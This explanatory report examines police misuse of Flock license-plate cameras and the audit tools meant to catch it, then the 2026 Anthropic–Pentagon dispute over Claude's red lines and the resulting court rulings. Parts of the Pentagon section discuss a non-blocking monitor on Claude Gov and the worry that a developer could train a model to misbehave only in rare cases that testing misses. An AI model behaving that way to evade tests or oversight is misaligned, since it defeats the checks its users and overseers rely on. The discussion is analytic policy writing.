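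A year after Langley promised to help agencies understand their sharing settings, Pflugerville, Texas, switched off and covered its Flock cameras. A resident's records request had revealed that hundreds of outside agencies had unauthorized access to the city's data. It is unclear whether someone at the city or at Flock had opened that access. A setting that admits only individually named agencies would have prevented it, provided the city knew which setting was active. A city employee could also have spotted the outside agencies in Flock's monthly report.

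The Institute for Justice records several more cases in which outsiders got data that a law or local policy should have kept from them.

| Place | What happened | Which limit failed | Would another setting have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dayton, Ohio | More than 140 agencies ran immigration-related searches over several years, against city policy | The city's policy, which its sharing setting did not match | Yes, sharing only with agencies that the city had vetted |
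| San Francisco | Out-of-state agencies ran more than 1.6 million searches, some for immigration enforcement, which state law forbids | State law | Yes, the block on out-of-state access that Flock later built for California |
| Eagan and other suburbs in Minnesota | Out-of-state agencies could search for civil immigration cases, though state law allows only criminal ones | State law | Yes, sharing within Minnesota only |
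| Richmond, Virginia | The system's administrator gave access to a federal firearms analyst, who ran immigration searches against department policy | The department's policy | Probably not, because the administrator controls access |
| Louisville, Kentucky | A detective gave his login to a federal drug agent, against city policy | The detective's conduct | No sharing setting would have |
| Sparks, Nevada | Police received "immigration violation" alerts from ICE, though their policy bars using Flock for immigration enforcement | The department's policy | Yes, if the department can drop those alerts |

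Sharing settings would have prevented the largest breaches, which involved many agencies and, in San Francisco, more than a million searches. They do much less to stop a single insider who passes on access, as in Richmond and Louisville. This is a reason to put limits on location into the software first and leave favors between officers to discipline and audits.

Narrow sharing is also technically possible. Flock told 404 Media that cameras owned by private companies have more restrictive sharing options than those owned by government agencies (*Home Depot and Lowe's Share Data From Hundreds of AI Cameras*). Flock therefore chose to give police the broader options.

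### What the police gain from the cameras

Police and Flock respond to the misuse cases by pointing to crimes the cameras help solve. Flock says its cameras record 20 billion plate scans a month and help officers investigate 1 million crimes a year. Langley often cites the abduction of a girl in Tennessee, in which police used Flock to stop the abductor. Lartey reports that Governor Kehoe of Missouri called the readers an "incredibly effective crime-fighting tool" even as he restricted them. Christian Quinn, a former police commander in Fairfax County, Virginia, who now advises agencies and technology vendors, told The Washington Post that officers usually need plate information quickly and that overly restrictive rules could discourage police from using the readers.

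Flock's figure of 1 million crimes counts investigations in which its cameras helped, including cases that police would have solved anyway. That is about one investigation for every 240,000 scans, so nearly all the records concern drivers whom nobody suspects. Still, even a tenth of Flock's figure would be 100,000 investigations a year, and some of them would concern abducted children.

Langley said of a Georgia chief who had tracked a former partner that the man would have done it one way or another, and that the cases Flock had helped with made this "a trade-off that I can make". Officers did misuse police data before Flock existed. The Marshall Project (2026) notes that a decade ago the Associated Press found hundreds of cases in which officers had searched confidential databases for romantic partners, neighbors or journalists. But officers could not use an older database of addresses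 to see where a woman had driven that morning. Bakely's former boyfriend sent her messages about her errands, sometimes within minutes, from 15 miles away.

Langley compares having the cameras with not having them, but most of the proposed limits would leave the cameras in place. A detective on a real case usually has a case number, so requiring one adds only a few seconds to a search. Excluding out-of-state agencies would hinder investigations more, because some criminals cross state lines, and requiring a warrant for every search would hinder them more still. Evidence that the cameras solve crimes is a reason to keep them, but it does not justify each of their current settings.

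## What audit logs and audit software catch

Flock's software logged the improper searches described above, in some cases hundreds by one officer before anyone checked. A log can stop misuse only if someone reads it, picks out a bad search among thousands of ordinary ones, and has the power to act. In 2026 Flock automated part of that work with a program called Audit Assistance, which it is making compulsory for police.

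### What a log contains

Have I Been Flocked?'s *How to Request Audit Logs* describes the several logs that Flock keeps for each department. The organization log covers searches by the department's own staff. Each row records the officer, plate, time, reason, case number if the officer entered one, period searched and number of cameras searched.

The network log covers searches by outside agencies. Flock's monthly reports to administrators have named the outside officers and their targets, while the downloadable log, according to the guide, replaces the officer's name and the plate with asterisks. The masking protects investigations, but a town reading the download can hardly tell whether one outside officer searched for the same car 600 times or 600 officers searched once each.

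A separate event log records changes to the system, such as new users, new watch lists and altered sharing settings. If it also records changes made by Flock's own staff, it might settle disputes like the one in Pflugerville, where it is unclear who opened the city's cameras to hundreds of agencies.

None of these logs can show whether a stated reason is true, because the reason field holds whatever the officer typed or picked. The ACLU (2026), replying to Flock's August announcement, wrote that officers had got searches past an earlier filter by entering "investigation" or "hehehe". Flock later replaced the text box with a drop-down menu, which keeps out nonsense but gives a dishonest officer a list of acceptable answers. The logs also can't show who was at the keyboard when officers share a login, or whom an officer told afterward.

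To test a logged reason, an auditor has to compare it with something outside the log, such as a case file, a dispatch record or a duty roster. In Security Management's *Clocking Flock*, Eric Atstupenas, the general counsel of the Massachusetts Chiefs of Police Association, recommends that supervisors check justifications against case records and schedule audits at random. He says they should look hardest at searches with no case, searches of an officer's own plate, and searches of plates that belong to spouses, former partners or acquaintances, especially outside working hours. Finding the last group takes more work, because the log doesn't show whether an officer knows a plate's owner.

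### How Audit Assistance works

Flock released Audit Assistance in April 2026 as a free option. Police Magazine's *Flock Safety Introduces Audit Assistance, Its Latest Trust & Compliance Tool* (2026), a company press release, describes auditing until then as manual, tedious and reactive. The software continuously compares a department's searches with the department's typical usage and alerts the system's administrators or the command staff when it finds an unusual pattern. An administrator then looks at the searches, documents the review and decides what to do.

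Comparing an officer's searches with typical usage in their department works less well where misuse is common. An officer who runs seven searches a day for personal reasons stands out in an office where most people run one, but would stand out less in a department where such searches were common. The comparison might work badly in Niceville, Florida, for example, if the offender there was right about how many colleagues misused the system.

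Langley's August announcement says that a user's activity must meet "defined criteria" for abnormal behavior, but it does not list them. Secrecy has a purpose, since an officer who knew the limit could stay just below it, but it also prevents a city council from judging whether the tool looks for the right things.

### What Flock changed on August 13

The announcement combined new requirements with options that a customer can ignore.

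| Change | Can a police department decline it? | What the department still decides | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit Assistance | No | Who reviews the alerts and what happens next | Optional since April, compulsory by the end of the year |
| Automatic lockout after abnormal searches | No | Whether to restore the user's access | Announced, with no date of its own |
| Case code for each search | No, but officers can bypass it in emergencies | How carefully to check the codes | Optional since July 2025, compulsory by the end of the year |
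| Offense filter for outside agencies | Yes | Which offenses to allow | Available since August |
| Seven-day retention | Yes | Any period that state and local rules allow | Default since August, but existing customers keep their old period |
| Multi-factor login | No | Nothing of substance | Compulsory since August |

A version of Langley's post dated November 11 still described the audit tool and case codes as upcoming requirements, so departments that had not switched them on by early December had a few weeks left to do so.

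The lockout stops a suspicious user from continuing to search before an administrator reviews the alert, which could protect someone who is being followed. Scripps News' *Kentucky officer accused of using police cameras to track ex* (2026) describes an officer arrested in August for allegedly searching for a former girlfriend more than 2,000 times. Almost any sensible limit would have suspended that account early on. The lockout will also suspend some honest officers. The New Bedford detective whose 70-odd welfare checks on one plate turned out to be legitimate might have had to stop work on the case until someone cleared the account.

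The case code comes from the department's records system and ties the search to a particular case, according to Rankin and Lauer. The ACLU asks why requiring it should help when officers so easily evaded the requirement to state a reason. One answer, as in New Bedford, is that a supervisor can look up a case but not a vague reason. But this works only if the supervisor opens the file, and Langley does not promise in the post that the software will check whether a code belongs to a real case.

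Officers also run legitimate searches before a case exists, for instance when a caller has just reported a car stolen. The City of Raleigh already handles this by accepting a case number, a warrant number, a dispatch number or some other unique identifier. Flock offers an emergency override, which lets the search run and flags it for an administrator. An administrator can check every override if there are only two a month, but will probably start approving them unread if there are 40 a day.

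The offense filter works only if searchers are honest about the offense, a weakness the Texas case exposed. The multi-factor login, which requires a second proof of identity, should make it harder to share a password with a federal agent, as the Louisville detective did. It would not have stopped the Indianapolis officer who said he used a colleague's account already open on his laptop.

Langley justified the seven-day retention default by saying that over 90 percent of searches without a full plate happen within a week of the recording. That figure leaves out searches for a known plate, the kind run by most officers who stalked people. A shorter retention period also does little to stop someone who looks up the same car every day. It mainly limits how much of a driver's past an officer can see in one search, which protects everyone in the records and only incidentally addresses misuse.

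Departments that adopt seven-day retention get a free feature called Evidence Mode, which preserves selected data for an active investigation. The ACLU, which recommends 48 hours, called the shorter default a possible step in the right direction but worried about this exception. The exception would do little to weaken the limit if Evidence Mode saves only the sightings that detectives identify as evidence, but the ACLU argues that it could end up keeping all of Flock's data indefinitely if it saves everything a search touches.

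### Arrests and firings in Georgia

Most of the evidence in the tool's favor comes from Georgia, Flock's home state, where misuse of plate-reader data is a crime. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported in July that several departments there had announced arrests since Flock introduced the tool, which suggested misuse that had previously gone undetected.

Bibb County is one of the clearest cases of audit software catching suspected misuse. The sheriff's office said that Flock's auditing algorithm had flagged three separate queries, and the office cut off the deputies' access while internal affairs investigated. In August The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported that three deputies had been arrested on charges that included stalking, and that all three had resigned. Each had a personal relationship with the person searched for. The software apparently worked as intended, since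 the sheriff's account begins with the alerts and mentions no complaint from a victim.

The police in Savannah also credit the tool. After the six firings there, state agents arrested four of the former employees, three of them officers, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *4 former Savannah police employees arrested for misusing Flock cameras*. The mayor, Van Johnson, said that "the safeguards worked." The department did find the misuse and act on it, but state investigators have not disclosed how long it had gone on before the audit. Without that information, it is hard to judge how well the people being searched for were protected.

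Other cases are harder to credit to the software, because the agencies could have used either Audit Assistance or a manual check of the logs. *Tool for tracking Flock camera access leads to more police abuse allegations* (Croft, 2026) reports that DeKalb County suspended eight employees after an audit, without firing or charging any of them, and that an audit in Conyers led to the arrest of a dispatch supervisor accused of more than 30 improper searches between April and July. The Georgia Bureau of Investigation (2026) says the Albany police asked it to investigate five officers after "an internal audit" of the Flock system. The Conyers case is encouraging whichever method was used, because 30 searches in a few months is not an obvious outlier.

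Logs also help when no alert catches misuse in time. A former Polk County officer was arrested in August 2026 over searches made in 2024 and 2025, which investigators could still trace because Flock's logs are permanent. A former employee of the Effingham County sheriff's office allegedly used its system more than 60 times in three weeks after leaving the job. A simpler safeguard had failed in that case, because nobody had closed the account.

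The timing alone doesn't show that the tool led to the whole wave of arrests. Newspapers were reporting misuse throughout the summer, residents were complaining at council meetings, and departments had good reason to check their logs with or without new software. The Hall County sheriff criticized Flock even after his own audit ended with deputies losing their jobs. He said that law enforcement had failed as a profession and that the company had "failed from the beginning" by not building in safeguards, according to CBS News' *Georgia sheriff criticizes Flock after audit ends with deputies fired*.

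### Why catches do not reveal misses

Flock points out that departments identified more misuse after the tool arrived. The ACLU replies that this doesn't show whether the tool catches 95 percent of offenders or 5 percent, because nobody knows how many offenders there are and no independent evaluator has tested the tool.

Suppose a police force has 1,000 users, 10 of whom misuse the system. An audit tool flags 80 percent of those 10 and wrongly flags 2 percent of the other 990. Although the tool is fairly accurate, only 8 of the roughly 28 people it flags have misused the system.

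Now suppose a second force of the same size has 160 offenders and a tool that catches only 5 percent of them.

| | Force A | Force B |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Users who misuse the system | 10 | 160 |
| Share of them the tool flags | 80% | 5% |
| Offenders flagged | 8 | 8 |
| Honest users flagged (2%) | about 20 | about 17 |
| Total flagged | about 28 | about 25 |
| Offenders missed | 2 | 152 |

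Both police chiefs would truthfully announce that the software had caught eight officers. The total number of alerts would hardly help distinguish the two departments, since 28 and 25 are so close. The number of officers caught is the number of offenders multiplied by the detection rate, so a chief who knows only how many were caught cannot work out how many offenders there were or what share the software detected.

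The missing information is about the users the tool did not flag. If each force picked 50 of them at random and checked all their searches against case files, Force A would most likely find no offenders and Force B about eight. This would take some weeks of careful work but would not require Flock's secret criteria or cooperation. An evaluator could also have trusted staff run searches that imitate stalking and count how many the tool flags, though this would test only the kinds of misuse the evaluator thought of.

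Atlanta's published audit figures are good but leave much uncertain. City leaders said they had audited 115,578 searches from 2026 and flagged 0.07 percent, or roughly 79, for further review (Abusaid, 2026, *Flock audit finds dozens of questionable searches by Atlanta police officers*). The city stressed that a flag does not mean an officer broke a rule, and in September the police chief expected the investigation to take up to 60 days. One officer in New Bedford alone ran more than ten times as many questionable searches, so the result is some evidence that Atlanta has no comparable offender, if the audit method could have found one. It is weaker evidence that no officer looked up a neighbor twice and typed a plausible reason.

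### Auditors with too little time

The Atlanta figures also show why departments want software to check searches. Comparing each of the 115,578 searches with a case file for just one minute would take a reviewer about 1,900 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work, and a real check would take longer.

Norfolk is supposed to audit its plate readers under Virginia's 2025 law. The Institute for Justice says its lawsuit against the city showed that the people assigned to this are too understaffed to review searches effectively. The claim is plausible but calls for some caution, because the institute is the city's opponent in court and gave no staffing figures in its statement. Flock's new requirement does not fix such a shortage, because the tool shortens the list of searches to review but adds no reviewers.

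The city council in Austin, Texas, allowed a trial of license plate readers on the condition that the police audit the program and the city auditor review those audits. The Austin Office of the City Auditor's *APD License Plate Reader Audit Report* (2025) covers March to December 2024, well before Audit Assistance existed, and is mostly favorable. The auditors read all 286 forms that officers had filled in after stopping or trying to stop a car because of an alert, and found no incorrect or unjustified stops. The program had led to 165 arrests.

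The records of searches had more problems than the records of stops. Some officers had searched the database without the case number that department policy required, and some entries appeared to give no reason for the search. A police unit contacted officers or their supervisors to correct such entries, but it did this when staff were available, with no schedule or set method. The unit learned only late in the process that the department had granted three data requests from other agencies.

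Austin's short retention period also made it hard to count all the plates scanned, a figure the council wanted. Flock deleted the scans after seven days, so staff had to extract the figures every week, and they missed enough weeks that the department had to estimate the total at about 75 million. The police blamed guidance from Flock that it would keep the figures for 30 days. Deleting drivers' records quickly is still worth doing, but a city that does it has to decide in advance which anonymous totals to keep.

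The audit led the police to ask Flock to make the software refuse any search without a case number. The police said Flock expected to do this by October 2025. Department policy had already required the number, but officers had left it out.

### Draft One and the missing first draft

A log helps only if the developer decides to keep the right information. Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras and supplied Austin's car-mounted plate readers, did not do this with Draft One. Draft One uses a large language model to turn body camera audio into a first draft of a police report, which the officer edits and signs.

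In July 2025 EFF criticized Axon for designing Draft One not to save the model's draft, so that only the officer's edited report remained. If that report contradicted the video, nobody could tell whether the software or the officer had added the false detail, and an officer accused of lying could blame the software. EFF also found that departments had no easy way to list all the reports Draft One had helped write. According to EFF, an Axon manager said the company chose not to keep the drafts, to spare police and prosecutors extra disclosure duties.

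There is a case for Axon's choice not to keep drafts. Police have never had to keep every rough version of a report, officers vouch for the final text under their own names, and the body-camera recording is kept and is a better record than any draft. But a model's draft, unlike an officer's own rough notes, can contain confident errors that the officer didn't make and, when tired, approves without noticing. Comparing drafts with final reports is the only way to measure how often this happens.

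A California law, SB 524, which Governor Newsom signed in October 2025, requires police to keep the first AI draft for as long as they keep the official report, to disclose on the report that they used AI, and to keep an audit trail showing who used it and which recordings it drew on. The officer must also sign to confirm that they reviewed the text. In California, neither Axon nor a police department can opt out of these requirements, but departments elsewhere depend on what the product saves.

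A defense lawyer in California can therefore compare the draft with the recording and the signed report. Flock's log can't be checked this way because no recording exists of an officer's reason for a search. It has to be checked against the case file, which the police control.

### Who reads the logs

The agency usually reviews its own logs. It is the best informed reviewer, because it has the case files, the duty rosters and some knowledge of its officers' past marriages, but it is also judging its own staff. The Austin auditors compared seven cities and found that two, Dallas and San Antonio, did not audit their plate readers. In Houston, whose officers ran nearly a million of the searches that included Dunwoody's cameras, the managers of the plate-reader program audited it twice a year. Atstupenas argues that the certainty of a review deters officers more than the severity of the penalty,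 which favors frequent small audits over a large one after a scandal.

After the Texas abortion search, Flock Safety said it had audited all searches on its license plate readers, a review that no police department could have done, and found no credible case of the abuse that reporters had described. But the company had a commercial interest in finding none, and it relied on a sheriff's account that records later contradicted. Even a developer that can see every search is poorly placed to judge what an unusual pattern means.

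Outside auditors have less at stake. Among the cities Austin looked at, Minneapolis used an independent party every two years and Seattle used its inspector general. A state official conducted the Illinois audit that found improper federal access to plate data. Such auditors can demand case files, and they could run the random check of unflagged users described above. But their audits are infrequent, and an officer can follow someone for a long time in two years. Outside audits work best alongside an agency's monthly reviews and Flock's alerts, to test whether either one works.

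Members of the public have found some cases that none of these readers did, mostly by obtaining logs through records requests. More than 1,500 agencies also publish a Flock transparency page. According to the website Have I Been Flocked?, the search logs on those pages, where they exist, give only an anonymous user code, the date, the number of cameras and the reason. In a 2025 guide quoted by the site, Flock advises agencies to consider removing plates, search reasons and case numbers before releasing the fuller logs. Agencies have a legitimate reason to do so, because publishing the plates would alert suspects that detectives were looking for them and show everyone else which neighbors had interested the police. But without those three fields, a reader has almost no way to recognize misuse.

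Privately notifying the person whose car an officer improperly searched for would avoid that problem. In Bibb County, it was unclear whether the people the deputies had allegedly tracked knew about it. Atstupenas advises chiefs who announce a case of misuse to say whether they have told the victim.

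## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Residents can request a police department's search logs but not the records of a classified military system. A developer that wants to limit military use therefore has little to rely on except its contract and the model itself. In 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, use its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a person making the decision. The department declared the company a risk to its supply chain, and two federal courts have issued opposite rulings on that decision.

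### Terms the Pentagon had already accepted

Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California gives the fullest account of the dispute in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through platforms run by Anthropic's partners.

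Anthropic's terms for this work were looser than its commercial ones. By January 2026 they allowed foreign intelligence analysis, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. They had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, and those two bans became the company's red lines.

The department had not treated the bans as a danger. While they were in force, it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Lin found no record of a supply-chain concern before March 2, 2026.

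Anthropic also could not enforce the bans. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful activity and sometimes block it. Claude Gov has only a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score but cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. If an analyst had used Claude Gov to compile files on thousands of Americans, the company would probably have learned of it only from a leak.

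### From the January memorandum to the ban

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a department platform. The department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two red lines.

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made that demand general policy. His memorandum on AI strategy ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision into every department contract for AI services. One section of the memorandum was headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". Emil Michael, the under secretary leading the talks, kept exchanging draft contract language with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, so there may still have been some room to compromise.

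Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. By Anthropic's undisputed account, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He then gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would either designate the company a supply-chain risk, treating Claude as a danger to national security, or invoke the Defense Production Act, treating Claude as essential to national security. He said the Act could compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

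Amodei refused publicly on February 26, writing that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" give the department what it wanted. At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments such as Defense six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defense.

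Civilian agencies acted within hours. The General Services Administration suspended Claude on its AI platform, the Office of Personnel Management blocked access, and State Department staff were told to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". The next day, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to authorize a Claude model.

On March 2, Michael wrote the memorandum that justified the designation, in which he called Anthropic a "hostile party". Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." On March 5, the department's chief information officer told its components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

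### The department's case

The department argues that Congress and the president decide what the military may do, and that a supplier should have no part in that decision. Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors would never hold "any veto power" over the department.

The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in a February statement carried by WFMD that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If Parnell was right, the department would have given up little by accepting Anthropic's two red lines, so its refusal looks odd. The best explanation is that "mass surveillance" and "autonomous weapons" are imprecise terms. A search of foreign communications can sweep in thousands of Americans, and a missile-defense system may have to fire faster than anyone can approve the shot. The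 department wanted to decide such cases itself, without asking whether a company's definition covered them.

Michael said that at a meeting on December 4, 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call the company in real time for an exception to a red line. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy. But if Michael described the offer accurately, he had good reason to dislike it, because a commander cannot plan an operation that depends on an exception the company may refuse.

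The department also pointed to an operation abroad. Michael wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in it, which made him worry that the company might disable its software. Press reports that Anthropic put before the court identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The evidence for Michael's concern is thin, since the record before Lin did not show whether the executive was asking about Claude's abilities, the law or the ethics of the mission. Anthropic took no step to stop the use, and before the ban Amodei told the department that the company had no objection to it.

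In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Joel Thayer (2026) argues that the military needs suppliers it can rely on. Thayer is a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that backed the department in court. He accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but he objects to a vendor selling a mission-critical system while keeping control over its lawful uses, because military planners then cannot be sure what they have bought. This is a good reason to choose another supplier, which Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department do, but a weaker reason to bar every defense contractor from dealing with Anthropic.

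### Anthropic's case

Anthropic gave a different reason for each red line. On surveillance, it argued that "AI fundamentally changes what is possible" in ways that existing law was not written to address. American law often restricts the government's collection of information more tightly than its use of information it already has. For instance, Congress has not stopped agencies from buying location data from brokers. When people had to read these records, there were too many to get through, which protected almost everyone. A language model could read them all and write a profile of each person, and every step might be legal. Parnell's assurance that mass surveillance is illegal would then apply only to the kinds that the law already recognizes.

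Anthropic also gave a technical reason, that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. The department can answer this concern more easily, because it could test for the problem and limit the data that Claude can reach.

Until Congress updates the law, a company has some reason to withhold the tool. But "mass surveillance" is hard to define, and a company that reserves the right to define it gains some influence over intelligence work.

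Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the consequences of a mistake. Language models sometimes make errors or act against their developers' intentions, and the risk grows when nobody supervises them. Amodei told Michael that the company's proposals were based on "our understanding of how these particular models behave" and did not second-guess the department's expertise in running operations.

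The argument from reliability will lose force as models improve, and they improved quickly during 2026. The military can also run its own tests. If unreliability is the reason for the ban, Anthropic should be able to name a level of performance at which it would lift the ban, and Lin's ruling mentions no such level. Amodei's other statements suggest that reliability was only part of the reason. The company also said that removing the limits would "contradict our deeply held values". It is entitled to refuse on those grounds, but better test scores would not resolve that objection.

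Accused of seeking a veto, Anthropic replied that it had never tried to limit its technology "in an ad hoc manner". It said the two bans had been in its terms from the start and the department was free to stop buying.

### Whether Anthropic could reach into a deployed model

Michael's March 2 memorandum rested largely on the fear that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". The evidence in Lin's case went against the claim that Anthropic could do this.

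Thiyagu Ramasamy, who heads Anthropic's public-sector business, described under oath how the department gets a model. Anthropic gives the finished model to the department or its main contractor. Cloud providers and the department then test it, partly with prompts that mimic real tasks, and the department decides whether to approve it. After that, the model does not change. Anthropic cannot read the department's prompts or shut the model down, and it cannot alter the model with a patch as an ordinary software company would. To change Claude's behavior, it has to train a new model, which goes through the same testing.

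Ramasamy works for Anthropic, so his account needs checking. The department was well placed to contradict it, since it ran the systems and was auditing them for malicious changes, but it produced no evidence of a back door and did not claim that the audit had found one. Michael's claims also changed. On March 17 he declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later he discussed only the risk in future updates. Government lawyers eventually wrote that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern".

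The remaining, more serious worry is that Anthropic, which decides how to train each new version, could in principle train one to fail in certain situations. Tests with realistic prompts would probably reveal a model that openly refuses military work, but they would be less likely to reveal one that misbehaves only in rare circumstances, because testers have to think of those circumstances first. The department could keep the old version, but it would fall behind. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, found this persuasive and wrote that the department cannot use systems that "remain trapped in amber".

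That concern applies to every developer, though. In the California case, the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its objection to Anthropic in particular was that it did not trust the company, but it had no evidence that Anthropic had tampered with a model or planned to.

### Two laws and two courts

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9 because the department had based its designation on two laws. The laws define a supply-chain risk differently, which is partly why the courts reached opposite results.

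| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252, a defense purchasing law that dates from 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Definition of the risk | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system | "Any person" may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
| Other actions under review | Trump's order to all agencies and Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic | None |
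| Early ruling | March 26, injunction for Anthropic | April 8, refusal to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | August 27, mostly for Anthropic | September 25, for the department by 2 to 1 |

Lin's March injunction restored the situation that existed before Trump's order. It did not require the department to use Claude, and the department could still switch to other suppliers by lawful means. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay, and the appeal is on hold at both sides' request.

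Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend the designation under the 2018 law while the case went on. The three judges refused but agreed to decide the case quickly. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war.

Lin's August ruling went much further than the injunction. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and the Fifth by punishing the company without first giving it a chance to respond. She relied heavily on the government's own statements, including Michael's written claim that the risk grew because Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press" and Hegseth's accusation of "arrogance".

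She also held that Anthropic did not fit the definition in Section 3252, which covers covert sabotage, because the company had openly insisted on a contract term. The department had also broken the law's procedures. It never told Congress which milder measures it had considered, and Michael, Anthropic's opponent in the negotiations, wrote a risk assessment that the regulations assign to the under secretary for intelligence. The government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings.

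In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion under the 2018 law. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the law does not require a bad motive. According to Bot Mutiny, the majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority found that Anthropic posed a risk of manipulating the product because it shapes Claude's behavior through training and forbids some uses.

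The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of Section 3252, because the 2018 law is broader. But the two courts disagree about why the government acted. The majority found that the department excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its speech. Lin found that the speech was a substantial cause, and she read one government filing as a concession that Anthropic would have been punished even if it had signed. If she read it correctly, the refusal cannot be the whole explanation. However, the courts had somewhat different evidence of motive, because the majority was reviewing only the formal exclusion, while Lin was also reviewing the angry public orders.

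Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented in Washington. Because the 2018 law lists "manipulate" beside words such as "sabotage", she read "manipulate" to mean deceptive and subversive acts. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being designated a threat. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, likewise criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words described different threats. The majority's best answer is that Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 after using "adversary" in the earlier law, and courts normally assume such a change in wording reflects a change in meaning.

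On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant it because the full court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the exclusion under the 2018 law keeps Anthropic out of the department's supply chain despite its victory in California.

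### What the courts left open

Both courts ruled on whether the government had lawfully punished Anthropic, and neither held that the government must accept a supplier's limits. Lin wrote that the department is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", and Anthropic never claimed a right to the contract. Even if Anthropic won completely, the department could still insist on an "any lawful use" term and buy only from suppliers that agree to it.

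The courts also did not decide whether the red lines are wise, or whether an agency may lawfully use a language model to profile Americans from data it already holds. Someone under such surveillance would have to discover it and sue before a court could decide the second question.

Neither court decided whether the government can use the Defense Production Act to force a developer to supply a model without its restrictions, because Hegseth threatened to use the act but then chose the designation instead. A ruling that the government can do so would matter more to developers than the designation does. Anthropic could keep its red lines under an exclusion by accepting the loss of business, but refusing an order under the act might mean breaking the law.

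Before the D.C. Circuit's ruling, a developer that refused a contract term expected to lose the contract. Now any supplier that refuses one may also lose customers who sell to the military. CCIA, a technology trade group that backed Anthropic in court, criticizes in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) the uncertainty this creates for contractors.

Anthropic estimated that the government's measures, if fully enforced, would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers had contacted it with doubts, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to another company's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic gave these figures as a party to the lawsuit, but the government mainly responded that the company had kept growing, and by then an injunction was protecting it.

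### What OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed to

Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. OpenAI and Google then signed classified agreements that, on paper, kept Anthropic's two red lines.

OpenAI has more practical control than Anthropic had because its hosting is cloud-only and it has discretion over its own filters. Anthropic could not see the department's prompts or block them.

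OpenAI's red line on surveillance looks weaker than Anthropic's, however, because it defines the banned monitoring partly as "unauthorized or unconstrained." A program that the government's lawyers had authorized, with some internal limits, might fall outside that definition even if it covered millions of people. Anthropic's ban would apply to such a program whether or not it was lawful. The January memorandum also requires an "any lawful use" provision in every AI contract, so unless officials made an exception, OpenAI's contract contains both that provision and the company's limits. If they conflict, a court or the parties' lawyers will have to decide which prevails.

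In a message to staff on February 27, which The Information published, Amodei called OpenAI's "safety layer" "safety theater". His company competes with OpenAI and had lost the Pentagon's business that day. His criticism is fair on surveillance, which filters are bad at recognizing. It is less fair on weapons, because a drone that has to work without a connection cannot rely on a model in OpenAI's cloud.

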